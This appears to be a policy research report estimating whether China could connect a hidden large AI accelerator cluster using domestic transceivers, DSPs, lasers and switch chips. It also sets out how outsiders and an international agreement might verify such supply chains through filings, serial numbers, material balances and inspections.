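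Chinese EMLs are much scarcer. CIC's figures leave about 440 million yuan of fast-laser sales in 2025 for all suppliers outside the six largest. At Frost & Sullivan's average price of $8.10, that would buy 7.6 million 100G EMLs. The true Chinese figure must be lower, because some of those suppliers are foreign and some of the lasers were CW. (Lasers that Huawei and Accelink made for their own use would be extra.)

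Two companies' results suggest that it is much lower. Everbright earned only 41.2 million yuan in 2025 from communications chips and VCSELs, a type of laser for short links, according to *对《关于苏州长光华芯光电技术股份有限公司2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函》的回复* (2026), the auditor 天衡会计师事务所's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. That is the price of at most 700,000 EMLs. Customers were still testing Yuanjie's 100G EML in June 2026, according to 中财网, so its volume shipments began only recently.

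DSP output is the largest unknown. No Chinese company publishes a figure, so the table uses a range of zero to 1 million a year. Designing a reliable DSP and getting customers to approve it is harder than finding the factory space to make it. If half the chips worked, SMIC could make 500,000 DSPs from roughly 800 to 1,600 wafers. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 wafers a month on its advanced processes in 2025.

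The cluster would also need about 16,000 of Centec's 25.6T switch chips, since each accelerator has an 800G connection. At its early 2026 rate, Centec earns about 1.1 billion yuan a year from switch chips. If half of that came from the 25.6T chip, at an assumed price of 10,000 yuan each, Centec would sell about 56,000 of them a year.

The table shows what a tenth of one year's output could do without drawing on existing stock. The accelerator figure is an estimate of Huawei's 2025 shipments, reported in xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void*.

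| Part | Needed for 100,000 accelerators | Chinese output per year | Accelerators that a tenth of output could connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800G modules (assembly only) | 500,000 | 17–50 million | 340,000–1 million |
| CW lasers | 1–2 million | 17.7–74 million | 89,000–740,000 |
| EMLs, if used instead | 4 million | Under 7.6 million | Under 19,000 |
| DSPs | 500,000 | 0–1 million (assumed) | 0–20,000 |
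| 25.6T switch chips | About 16,000 | About 56,000 (assumed) | About 36,000 |
| Accelerators | 100,000 | About 800,000 | 80,000 |

The supply of DSPs limits the cluster's size most, followed by the supply of switch chips. The builder could take more than a tenth of a scarce part's output, but if that output is small, even all of it might not be enough. For example, if China made 100,000 DSPs a year, a full year's output would connect only 20,000 accelerators.

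### Stockpiles

A stock of foreign DSPs would change this result more than any likely increase in Chinese production. China's module makers need such stocks to keep their lines running, but the stocks are hard to measure from company accounts, which usually give a single value for all inventory or divide it only into broad groups such as raw materials and finished goods. A large sum under raw materials could represent DSPs, lasers or circuit boards, and some of these goods may be in Thailand. Centec's inventory could likewise include thousands of 25.6T chips or none.

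Sales give a better sense of how many DSPs Innolight uses and might hold. DIGITIMES reported that Innolight's revenue was 27.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, or 5 to 10 million modules at an average price of 2,800 to 5,600 yuan. At that rate, it uses 500,000 DSPs in five to nine days. If it kept a month's supply, it would have 1.7 to 3.3 million, though some would be at its foreign factories. The state could take enough for the example cluster and leave Innolight short for about a week.

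A cloud company could also move finished modules from an ordinary data centre to a hidden cluster without buying anything. If China bought nearly 10 million fast modules in 2025, about one in twenty would be enough for 100,000 accelerators. The company could move switches too, and about 8,000 imported 51.2T switch chips would replace the 16,000 from Centec.

Stored parts should last long enough for this to work. Manufacturers typically ship chips in sealed bags that protect them from moisture for at least a year, and technicians can dry older chips by baking them before assembly. Lasers age mainly while running, so they can keep for years in dry storage. Finished modules are even easier to store because they are ready to plug in.

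Parts usually become outdated before they stop working. CIC puts the gap between mass production of 400G and 800G modules at about four years, and between 800G and 1.6T at less than three. A commercial operator might not want a four-year-old module, but a state could still use it, as DeepSeek's 400G training network suggests.

An agreement that tracked only new purchases would miss anything bought before it took effect. Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need, before the United States banned their export to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that this was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators. Network parts would be much cheaper to stockpile. An extra 500,000 DSPs would add only about 1% to what Chinese module makers use in a year, so the purchase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

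EMLs would be harder to buy in advance. TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, estimates that the world can make about 50.7 million EMLs and CW lasers a month. The example cluster's 4 million EMLs equal less than three days of that combined capacity. But Nvidia has reserved so much EML capacity that delivery times extend beyond 2027, according to I-Connect007's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain*. A Chinese builder would therefore find it easier to use CW lasers from Yuanjie.

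### Changing one assumption at a time

The estimate depends on several guesses, so it helps to see how much each one matters. The base case uses these assumptions:

- The builder has one year and can divert a tenth of Chinese output.
- China makes 17 million modules, 17.7 million CW lasers and 500,000 DSPs a year.
- The builder has a stock of 500,000 foreign DSPs and can reuse switches already in China.
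- Each accelerator needs five 800G modules, and each module has one DSP and two CW lasers.

The diverted output adds 50,000 DSPs to the stock of 500,000. At five DSPs per accelerator, the total would connect 110,000 accelerators. There would be enough CW lasers for 177,000 accelerators and enough modules for 340,000, so DSPs are the limiting part. Each row below changes only one assumption.

| Change to the base case | Accelerators the network parts could connect | Limiting part |
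|---|---|---|
| None | 110,000 | DSPs |
| No stock of DSPs | 10,000 | DSPs |
| Twice the stock of DSPs | 177,000 | CW lasers |
| Linear modules, without DSPs | 177,000 | CW lasers |
| Twice the Chinese output of DSPs | 120,000 | DSPs |
| EMLs instead of CW lasers | Under 19,000 | EMLs |
| Four CW lasers per module instead of two | 89,000 | CW lasers |
| Twice the Chinese output of CW lasers | 110,000 | DSPs |
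| Six modules per accelerator instead of five | 92,000 | DSPs |
| Huawei's design, with 18 linear 400G modules per accelerator | 49,000 | CW lasers |
| A quarter of output diverted instead of a tenth | 125,000 | DSPs |
| Two years to build instead of one | 120,000 | DSPs |
| New Centec switch chips only | 36,000 | Switch chips |

The estimate depends most on the stock of DSPs. Removing that stock cuts the estimate by more than 90%, while doubling Chinese DSP production raises it by only 9%. A verifier would therefore learn more by finding out how many DSPs Chinese companies have in storage than by precisely estimating how many they make.

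With linear modules, the builder could connect 177,000 accelerators even if China had no DSPs. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes a broader move towards linear modules and silicon modulators to reduce power use and heat, so a Chinese order for linear modules would not by itself suggest that the buyer was trying to avoid foreign chips.

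The result for Huawei's design is probably too low because it uses Yuanjie's 2025 sales. At the higher estimates for 2026, a tenth of Yuanjie's output would connect about 100,000 to 200,000 accelerators with this design.

### Whether accelerators run out first

In the base case, accelerators run out before network parts. A tenth of Huawei's estimated 2025 shipments is 80,000 accelerators, while the network parts could connect 110,000. The gap is small enough that a few changes would reverse it. If the builder took a quarter of all output, it would have 200,000 accelerators but only enough DSPs to connect 125,000, because the stock of DSPs would not grow with the share diverted. A larger stock or linear modules would solve the DSP shortage.

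The conclusion is firmer for modules and CW lasers. If each of Huawei's 800,000 accelerators used five modules, they would need 4 million modules and 8 million CW lasers in total. China buys several times that many modules each year, and Yuanjie sold more than twice that many lasers in 2025.

The supply of accelerators is uncertain too. The estimate of 800,000 is a forecast, and it leaves out Huawei's Chinese rivals and foreign accelerators already in China. Patel and colleagues found that most of Huawei's accelerators contained chips made by TSMC and that their memory came mainly from Samsung. In April 2025 they judged that CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, was still a year away from making high-bandwidth memory in reasonable volume. If domestic production did not replace the stock of foreign parts as it ran down, Huawei would make fewer accelerators, and network parts would be even less of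 a constraint.

Huawei's planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster would connect more than 520,000 accelerators, according to *Ascend 910*. That is equal to 65% of Huawei's estimated accelerator shipments in 2025. At five modules per accelerator, the cluster would need about 5.2 million CW lasers, or 29% of Yuanjie's 2025 sales. With conventional modules, it would also need 2.6 million DSPs, about five times the stock in the base case and roughly as many as Innolight uses in a month.

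## What outsiders can learn without China's cooperation

An analyst outside China can estimate how many fast transceivers a listed Chinese company sells and can sometimes identify its largest customers. These estimates don't add up to a reliable national total, because Huawei, the military and many unlisted firms publish too little. The easiest place to start is the foreign companies that still supply Chinese factories.

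### Foreign sellers' records

Marvell, Broadcom, Lumentum and other foreign suppliers know which chips they shipped, when, and to which buyer. Their public accounts, which appear a few weeks after each quarter, usually divide sales by region or shipping destination and don't give the number of DSPs that went to Chinese module makers. The US government can learn more, because American export rules require companies to keep export records for five years and show them to officials on request.

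The records become much less useful once the chips reach a factory, because Chinese module makers export most of their output. To estimate how many DSPs stayed in China, an analyst has to subtract the chips in exported modules from the chips that Chinese factories imported. An error of 1% in either number could hide enough DSPs for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Distributors make the problem worse, because a chip maker that sells to one in Taiwan or Hong Kong may not know which factory received the chips.

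### The Crealights prospectus

Stock-exchange filings by Chinese suppliers can help trace parts from the factory to the customer. The most detailed filing is usually the prospectus, which a company publishes when it first sells shares. Crealights Technology's *Global Offering*, the prospectus for its June 2026 listing in Hong Kong, is especially useful because 90% of the company's 2025 revenue came from mainland China.

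Crealights gives revenue and average prices for each speed, but unit sales only for all speeds together. An analyst can estimate unit sales at each speed by dividing revenue by average price. These estimates cover both transceivers and active optical cables, which are fibres with a transceiver fixed to each end.

| Speed | 2025 revenue (million yuan) | 2025 average price (yuan) | Estimated units, 2024 | Estimated units, 2025 |
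|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100G and below | 18.2 | 115 | 182,000 | 159,000 |
| 200G | 288.1 | 766 | 302,000 | 376,000 |
| 400G | 671.4 | 962 | 199,000 | 698,000 |
| 800G and above | 194.7 | 1,557 | 33,000 | 125,000 |

The estimates for 2025 add up to 1.36 million units, within 5% of the 1.30 million that Crealights reports selling. The method depends on current prices. The average 400G price fell from 1,343 yuan to 962 yuan in a year, so an analyst who used the 2024 price would have undercounted 2025 sales of 400G units by about 200,000.

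Crealights' prices also suggest that China buys more modules than Frost & Sullivan's average prices imply. Crealights charges less than those averages and attributes the difference to its mainly Chinese customers, since the most expensive modules tend to go abroad. At Crealights' prices, China's 2025 spending on AI modules would have bought 10.7 to 17.4 million modules, instead of 5.9 to 12.6 million. A hidden order for 500,000 would then be an even smaller share of the market.

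The prospectus replaces customers' names with letters but describes each company. Some of the descriptions are specific enough to identify the buyer.

| Customer | Description | 2025 purchases (million yuan) | Likely identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Hangzhou e-commerce and cloud company listed in Hong Kong and New York | 256.8 | Alibaba |
| C | Private internet company in Shanghai with registered capital of 1.5 million yuan | 251.6 | Unclear |
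| G | Private Beijing company in short video, news and social media | 183.3 | ByteDance |
| H | Private Beijing company selling cloud equipment and services for industry | 180.6 | Unclear |
| A | Private maker of electronic and fibre connectors in Illinois | 88.8 | Molex |

Customers C and H together accounted for 35% of Crealights' revenue. They would have bought about 480,000 modules and cables at the company's average price, though probably few ran at 800G. Customer C's purchases grew more than twentyfold in two years, to 168 times its registered capital, the sum its owners have pledged to the business. A large internet group could use a small subsidiary to buy equipment, so this isn't suspicious in itself. But an analyst can't tell from the prospectus which group that would be or where the modules went.

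Even a named customer may not be the end user. Crealights sells through distributors and to system integrators, which assemble equipment for other companies' data centres. Direct sales to end users fell from 86% of its revenue in 2023 to 45% in 2025, so end users became harder to identify as the company grew. Crealights also acknowledges that some of its customers, which it does not name, are on the US Entity List or other restricted lists. It says its own products fall outside US export controls on China.

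The information about suppliers is also incomplete. Three companies in Taiwan and Hong Kong provided 49% of Crealights' purchases in 2025, and at least one of them is a distributor. No American DSP maker appears among its five largest suppliers. Yet Crealights' 1.6T module uses a 3 nm DSP, which no Chinese factory is known to make, so the chip's designer may be selling through a distributor.

The prospectus may contain an error about Crealights' largest supplier, a semiconductor company in New Taipei City that sold it 433 million yuan of parts. The prospectus describes these parts as electrical chips in 2023 and 2024 but as optical chips in 2025. Its description of a Hong Kong supplier's parts changes from optical to electrical chips, so somebody may have swapped the two labels. An analyst who relied on the 2025 table could mistake spending on DSPs and other electrical chips for spending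 on lasers.

Comparing production with sales is even more misleading. Crealights' Suzhou factory reports making 2.12 million units in 2025, about 820,000 more than the whole company sold. This gap is weak evidence of hidden sales, even though it is larger than the number of modules in a 100,000-accelerator cluster. Crealights adjusts its production figures for the time that non-standard products take to make, so production and sales are not counted in the same units. Some of the output may also have gone into stock. An outsider therefore can't use these figures for a material balance, which compares what a factory made with what it sold, stored and scrapped.

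The information also arrives late. Crealights published the prospectus on 18 June 2026 with sales figures up to the end of 2025, so a sale from January 2025 took 17 months to appear. The company's regular reports will appear sooner after the sales they cover but may contain less about customers. Hong Kong's rules require annual reports to give the shares of revenue from the largest customer and from the five largest combined, but not to describe each customer.

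### Tenders and teardowns

Public tenders can reveal a purchase before delivery, often several months ahead. China's state-owned telecoms companies have to invite open bids for most large purchases, and they publish the quantities and later the winners. In 2024, China Mobile sought bids for about 8,000 AI training servers. At the usual eight per server, these would hold about 64,000 accelerators.

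However, a tender may cover data centres in several provinces rather than one cluster, and the buyer may order less than it planned. Transceivers and switches may also come bundled with the servers, with no separate quantity listed. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are private companies and can negotiate with suppliers without publishing a tender.

Teardowns, in which engineers take a device apart, provide much better evidence about who made a chip. In 2023, within days of a new Huawei phone going on sale, TechInsights bought one and found a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. A teardown could also show whether a recent Huawei transceiver contains a Chinese DSP, or how many switch chips a recent Huawei switch uses. But shops don't sell AI supernodes, so an analyst might wait months or years for a sample. One sample also can't show how many the factory made.

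Serial numbers can sometimes help with quantity. Allied statisticians in the Second World War used the numbers on captured German tanks to estimate production. If a maker numbers its products consecutively from 1, and an analyst has a random sample of *k* products with a highest number of *m*, the estimated total is:

*N* = *m* × (1 + 1/*k*) − 1

Outsiders can estimate how many transceivers a maker has produced from the serial numbers on a sample. If the highest serial number among five transceivers were 50,000, that would suggest a production run of about 60,000. A maker can defeat this method by skipping or scrambling numbers, and a sample bought from one dealer may come from a single batch, which would make the estimate unreliable.

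### Secret intelligence

Secret intelligence may be the only way to learn about a cluster that its owner never mentions in public. An informant in a module factory or an intercepted message could reveal an order before it is delivered, and even where it is going. Coverage is likely to be patchy, though, and a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source. Other states would have to decide whether to believe an accusation they couldn't check.

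Intelligence agencies can also misread a purchase. In 2002, most US agencies judged that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. American investigators later concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. Transceivers have many more innocent uses than those tubes did, so an unexplained order would be weak evidence unless the agency also knew about the accelerators, the site or the purpose.

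### Purchases that leave no public record

A sale inside China creates an invoice for the tax authorities but no customs record. If neither the buyer nor the seller is publicly listed, there may be no public record.

Huawei poses a larger problem because it makes many parts for its own systems. Though unlisted, it publishes an annual report, but the report doesn't give HiSilicon's sales or the number of accelerators, switch chips and transceivers that Huawei makes. Its telecoms and computing infrastructure division had revenue of about 370 billion yuan in 2024. The 1.8 million linear modules for a 100,000-accelerator cluster of Huawei's design would cost about 1.7 billion yuan at Crealights' 400G price. That is less than 0.5% of the division's revenue, so even much more detailed accounts might not show the modules.

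Hisense Broadband can also supply some of its own parts. It can make 12.2 million optical chips a year and already mass-produces 75 mW continuous-wave lasers.

Military purchases are harder still to follow. The Chinese military publishes some notices for ordinary equipment but keeps sensitive contracts within a group of approved suppliers. Chinese law also exempts projects involving state secrets from open bidding when such bidding is unsuitable. If a military buyer bought through an integrator, the module maker's accounts might show only a sale to the integrator, with nothing to distinguish it from a commercial sale.

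### Secrecy and disclosure rules

China has recently tightened the rules on what companies can publish and what outsiders can collect. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Provisions for the Administration of the Deferment and Exemption of Listed Company* (2025) took effect in July 2025. They allow companies listed on mainland exchanges, including Innolight, Eoptolink, Yuanjie and Centec, to delay or omit information that involves state secrets or certain commercial secrets.

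The China Securities Regulatory Commission allows companies to withhold the names of customers and suppliers from their annual reports. Companies must keep records of each omission for at least ten years and send them to the regulator and stock exchange after each periodic report. Chinese officials can therefore look up what a company has left out, while foreign analysts may see only a letter in place of a name, or a combined total.

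Mainland companies could already withhold some information, and the new rules also aim to stop them from abusing that right. But the rules remove one useful clue by forbidding companies from using their secret work to promote themselves. In its note on the rules, the China Securities Regulatory Commission complains that some companies had done this, which could lead to leaks.

Unlisted companies also face limits on what they can disclose. The State Council's *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Disclosure* (2024) apply to all registered businesses and require official approval before anyone publishes company information that involves state secrets, national security or the public interest.

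Research inside China has also become riskier. In 2023, China expanded its counter-espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data related to national security. The same year, state security officers raided Capvision, a firm that connects investors with industry experts for interviews. Such interviews are a common way to learn about factory output and orders.

Article 13 of State Council Order No. 834, which Premier Li Qiang signed on 31 March 2026, directs authorities to act against people who break Chinese laws or rules while investigating supply chains inside China. Reading a prospectus abroad would not normally fall under the article, but paying a factory employee for confidential sales figures might. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a law firm's commentary with a translation of the order, describes the article more broadly than its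 text, as a ban on unauthorised investigations and information-gathering.

The order's effect depends on how officials apply it. White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* notes that the order does not define "investigation". The firm expects officials to focus on work they consider harmful to national interests, not ordinary commercial checks. A foreign project to find undeclared Chinese clusters would be much more likely to count as harmful than an investor's visit to a factory.

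The order also requires officials to draw up a list of key sectors. Yicai Global's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security* mentions integrated circuits as a field that needs such lists. Officials had not published one when CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* appeared in spring 2026. In *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts to Protect Its Supply Chains*, Faegre Drinker expects the list to bring new limits on collecting data and sending it abroad.

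The order also provides for reserves of goods and spare production capacity in key sectors. If China used this power to stockpile DSPs, a foreign seller might notice a surge in demand but not know whether the chips were for a reserve, ordinary production or a hidden cluster. A state reserve would not appear in the inventories that module makers report.

### How the evidence changes as imports fall

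Foreign sellers' records can stop being useful for finding a hidden cluster long before China stops importing parts. The builder could use Chinese parts in the hidden cluster and imported parts in commercial data centres. Since a 100,000-accelerator cluster needs only about 1% of the DSPs that Chinese factories use in a year, a verifier with perfect records of the other 99% could still miss it.

CW lasers have already passed this point, since Yuanjie sells several times as many in a year as such a cluster needs. Switch chips may pass it next, depending on how many 25.6T chips Centec can supply. Records of DSP sales should remain useful for longer, unless the builder uses linear modules.

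Falling imports would also be hard to interpret. Suppose foreign companies sell 5 million fewer DSPs to China in a year. Chinese factories might have switched to domestic chips, used up old stock, moved production to Thailand or simply received fewer orders. Outsiders couldn't tell which happened from the sellers' records alone, and each explanation implies a different number of modules in China.

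### Wafers, machines and test equipment

China will probably depend on some foreign production equipment and materials even after it can make the finished parts. A verifier could try to track purchases of that equipment and those materials instead, but a cluster needs only a very small share of the output of a factory that uses them.

| Input | Amount needed for 100,000 accelerators | Comparison |
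|---|---|---|
| Indium phosphide for 1 million CW lasers | About 330 two-inch wafers if half the lasers work | About 0.2% of Yunnan Germanium's yearly capacity |
| Advanced chip production for 500,000 DSPs | 800 to 1,600 wafers | Half a day to a day of SMIC's estimated 2025 capacity |

Machines are even harder to tie to one cluster. Suppose a crystal-growth machine processes ten two-inch wafers a day for 300 days a year, and each wafer needs two rounds of growth. It would finish 1,500 wafers a year, or 4.5 million lasers at 3,000 working lasers per wafer. That would supply a 100,000-accelerator cluster in less than three months, and the machine could be used for the rest of its working life to make lasers for export or telephone networks.

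The timing of machine orders is also poor. Yuanjie's planned factory will take two years to build. The company must then install and adjust its machines, and customers must approve the lasers. Crealights says that mass production of a new module typically begins another six to ten months after production testing. A verifier might therefore see a machine order three years or more before the first module reached a cluster. By then, the machine's maker could not know where the lasers had gone.

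Testing and alignment equipment gives a more specific clue about what a factory can make. Crealights says that 1.6T modules require faster testing systems and more precise machines for aligning the optical parts. A verifier who learned of an order for such equipment could infer that a factory might be preparing to make faster modules, but not who would buy them. This clue may become less useful because Crealights is gradually introducing Chinese-made alignment machines and some Chinese testing systems.

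Supplies that factories use up, such as wafers, chemicals for growing crystal layers and spare parts, would be better evidence of current production than machines that last for years. A sharp rise in deliveries could show that a factory was making more lasers, unless it was just stockpiling. But making the lasers for one cluster would increase deliveries by only a tiny amount, and China already produces indium phosphide wafers itself.

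Upstream purchases are therefore most useful for forecasting. If a Chinese factory bought the machines and testers needed to mass-produce 200G EMLs, a verifier would have perhaps two or three years' warning before records of foreign EML sales became less informative.

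## What an agreement with China would have to include

An agreement could give a verifier factory records, a serial number on every module, and the right to check both, none of which foreign sellers or public filings can provide. But the records would come from companies that the Chinese state can direct, so the verifier would have to test them against evidence that is harder to falsify.

### What published proposals say about suppliers

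Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on accelerators and mention network equipment briefly or not at all. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment as one way to find an undeclared site, alongside satellites and challenge inspections (visits to places a state has not declared). For chip factories, it suggests instruments that count output, checks on material purchases, and monitors at the gates, but it doesn't apply these methods to factories that make network parts.

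*Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that a state can avoid customs checks by making its own chips, and also proposes factory inspections. Inspectors could estimate a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. This would work less well for transceivers, because their factories use many small alignment and test stations, which are easier to buy and move than lithography machines.

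*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, and secret sites may be hard to find. AI chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would restrict, and few companies make them. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, adds that many data centres don't train AI. The same reasoning counts against tracking transceivers, which ordinary data centres also use.

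*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that every verification tool is imperfect, so states should combine tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea by using information from data-centre suppliers as a supplementary check. It considers this check less robust than its main methods, which include security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and whistleblower programmes.

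MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the most detailed rules. Each state would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' serial numbers and "associated interconnects", and the state would update it at least every 90 days. The draft also provides for monitoring the production of AI chips and "relevant hardware", which an annex would define. Negotiators could add transceivers and switch chips to that annex. The draft names Huawei among the chip makers whose sales records authorities should collect, but no transceiver makers.

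Research published in 2026 does not fill this gap. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes confidential inventories of data centre hardware, including networking equipment. She rates their feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a data centre's traffic so that its owner can later show that the traffic matches the declared work, but it does not cover undeclared computing. None of these works examines Chinese transceiver or switch makers in detail, so the procedure described here adapts methods designed for accelerators or nuclear material.

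### Declaring factories and past output

Each Chinese module maker would first declare its plants and production lines, and its output at each speed over the past several years. Past output matters because a builder could use stored modules. China's industry ministry could collect the declarations and pass them to an international body.

The declarations would show each company's capacity and which plants were preparing to make faster products. A dishonest state could leave out a plant or understate past production. The verifier could check the declarations of listed companies, such as Innolight, against their audited revenue, but Huawei's accounts would be little help.

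Even a false declaration can be useful if it is detailed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that detailed reporting forces a cheating state to tell more specific lies. If China declared the output of each plant, a visit to one plant might be enough to disprove the declaration, whereas a verifier would need to know about most of the industry to disprove a national total.

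### Numbering modules and reporting buyers

Makers would then give each module a unique number. Pluggable modules already store a maker's name and serial number in a small memory chip, which a switch can read. However, resellers can rewrite this memory to make a module work in another brand's switches, so the housing would also need a mark that is hard to copy. The numbers alone would reveal little, but a database linking them to buyers would be very sensitive.

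A maker acting on the state's orders could give two modules the same serial number and send one to a declared data centre and the other to a hidden cluster. Inspectors would notice the duplicate only if they saw both modules. The maker could also produce a batch with no serial numbers.

Sellers would report every buyer, and buyers would report every delivery and where they installed the modules. The 2015 nuclear deal is a partial precedent, since it required Iran to tell an oversight body about a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. Comparing the sellers' reports with the buyers' would help catch a company cheating on its own, but a state that controlled both the seller and the buyer could make their false reports match.

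These reports would show where Chinese cloud companies were expanding and might reveal military computing sites. China would have to make an exception to its secrecy rules or let inspectors read the buyers' names without keeping copies. Front companies could still hide the real buyer, so inspectors would need to confirm that the modules were at the reported site.

### Working out a material balance

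The IAEA compares a facility's list of its nuclear material with what inspectors find there. Krawec explains that the list gives the type, quantity, form and location of the material, along with changes since the last report. For a module plant, the calculation would be:

Missing modules = opening stock + production − deliveries − scrap − closing stock

The example below combines the accounts of all Chinese plants for one year, covering only modules made for domestic use. The figures are illustrative.

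| Entry | Modules |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 800,000 |
| Production for domestic use | 10,000,000 |
| Deliveries to declared buyers | 9,500,000 |
| Scrap | 200,000 |
| Closing stock | 1,000,000 |
| Missing | 100,000 |

The missing modules are only 1% of production, but they could connect 20,000 accelerators at five modules each, or about 5,600 at the 18 each that Huawei's design uses. If production for domestic use rose to 17 million modules, a missing 1% could connect 34,000 accelerators at five modules each.

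Inspectors would have to check exports too, because the same plants supply Chinese and foreign buyers and could record a domestic delivery as an export. If Chinese-owned makers produced all of their roughly 50 million fast modules a year in China, and inspectors couldn't account for 1% of them, those 500,000 or so modules would be enough for 100,000 accelerators.

### How accurate the accounts could be

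Transceivers are easier to account for than many nuclear materials. Inspectors can count transceivers one by one, and the serial numbers would show which were missing. Inspectors have to measure nuclear powders and liquids, and every measurement has some error.

Honest companies would still make mistakes in their counts. Some modules would be on trucks on the day of the count. Workers might repair a faulty module and count it twice, or forget to record samples sent to customers. Companies may also define production differently, as Crealights does. An error of 0.1 to 1% seems plausible once companies have used a common system for a few years, but that range is a guess.

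Because of random errors, the verifier can reduce false alarms only by missing more diversions. Suppose the errors in the national balance follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50,000 modules, or 0.5% of production. If the verifier investigated any gap above 100,000 modules, it would investigate an honest industry about 2% of the time. But it would catch a diversion of 100,000 modules only half the time, because a random error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To have a 95% chance of being caught, a diversion would have to be about 182,000 modules, enough for about 36,000 accelerators at five modules each.

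More frequent checks would produce more false alarms. If the verifier checked ten plants every month and investigated any gap larger than two standard deviations, it would expect about three false alarms a year. Raising the limit to three standard deviations would reduce that to about one every six years, but the verifier would then catch a diversion of two standard deviations only about one time in six.

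The verifier could do better by adding up the gaps over time. If errors in different months are independent, their typical total over a year is only about 3.5 times the typical error for one month, while a steady diversion adds up to 12 times the monthly amount. This wouldn't help with errors that always run in the same direction, such as when a plant regularly fails to record some of its scrap.

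Spare parts create another loophole, because data centres could hide working transceivers by reporting them as failed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes reseating transceivers, cleaning optics and replacing failed links as continual work in large clusters. If Chinese data centres held 30 million fast modules and 1% failed each year, they would need 300,000 replacements a year. By reporting 400,000 failures, they could hide 100,000 working modules. To prevent this, data centres would have to keep failed modules until inspectors had seen them destroyed. The draft agreement similarly counts a broken AI chip as working until its destruction is certified.

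### Production missing from the accounts

If a plant secretly makes 500,000 modules and leaves them out of both its production and delivery records, the totals still match and the balance shows no missing modules. The verifier therefore needs another way to estimate production, such as counters on test stations or records of the lasers and DSPs the plant received.

An undeclared assembly line could be small. If each module needed half an hour of testing, 29 test stations running continuously for a year could test 500,000. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently make leading AI chips in a secret factory, because such factories are too large and complex. A state could more easily hide module assembly in an ordinary electronics plant.

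Counting lasers would help only if the laser makers were honest, and the Chinese state could direct the laser maker Yuanjie as well as the module makers. Even a count accurate to within 1% could miss a substantial cluster. One percent of Yuanjie's 2025 sales was 177,000 lasers, enough for about 18,000 accelerators at two lasers per module and five modules per accelerator. Foreign companies' DSP sales to China would provide an independent check on conventional modules, but only while China still imported DSPs.

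### Inspecting plants and declared clusters

International inspectors or teams from other states could visit plants, probably with Chinese escorts. They would count stock, compare serial numbers with sales records, and look for undeclared production lines. Companies would worry about revealing their alignment methods and the share of modules that fail testing. Inspectors could protect some of these secrets by reading counters on the machines instead of studying the production process.

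Inspecting what leaves transceiver factories would be harder than it was for nuclear missile plants. The United States and the Soviet Union each posted 30 monitors at missile assembly plants in the other's territory, three plants in total. The monitors had to inspect only objects large enough to hold a banned missile. A fast transceiver is roughly 10 centimetres long, 2 wide and 1 thick, so 100,000 of them without packaging would fill only 2 to 3 cubic metres. A plant could ship them over several weeks in ordinary delivery vans.

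Cameras could reduce the number of visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses remote video inspections of data centres, which it describes as relatively invasive only during setup. Similar cameras could monitor a plant's test stations and loading bays, but they wouldn't show production at an undeclared plant.

At declared clusters, inspectors could choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those modules. If 100,000 of the 9.5 million delivered modules had been diverted, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if owners had also misplaced or misrecorded 0.5% of their modules, inspectors would expect to find one or two missing from that sample even without any diversion. A sample of 3,000 would make diversion much easier to distinguish from honest errors, because inspectors would expect about 15 missing modules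 from errors alone and about 47 with the diversion.

Switches could report the serial numbers of all their installed modules, which would make large samples practical. Inspectors would still need to remove a few modules and check the serial numbers on their housings against the reported ones, in case the owner had changed the switch's software. Owners would also have to keep modules on site for a minimum period, because otherwise they could claim to have just sold any that were missing.

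None of this would find a cluster that China had left out of its declarations, just as early nuclear inspections missed Iraq's secret facilities. An agreement would therefore need challenge inspections, with a deadline for granting access. China could delay a visit while workers removed equipment, or refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that a state could not benefit from blocking inspectors.

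### Comparing network parts with other things to monitor

Even if China made all its own network parts, a verifier could still monitor accelerators, electricity use and suspected sites. The table compares these options for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. It uses the earlier rough estimates of output, about 800,000 accelerators and 56,000 switch chips a year.

| What to monitor | Main advantage | How a state could defeat it |
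|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Few factories can make them; a 1% gap in output would be 8,000 | Hide production or use old and smuggled chips |
| Electricity | The cluster needs 100 to 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide | Disguise the site as heavy industry or falsify utility records |
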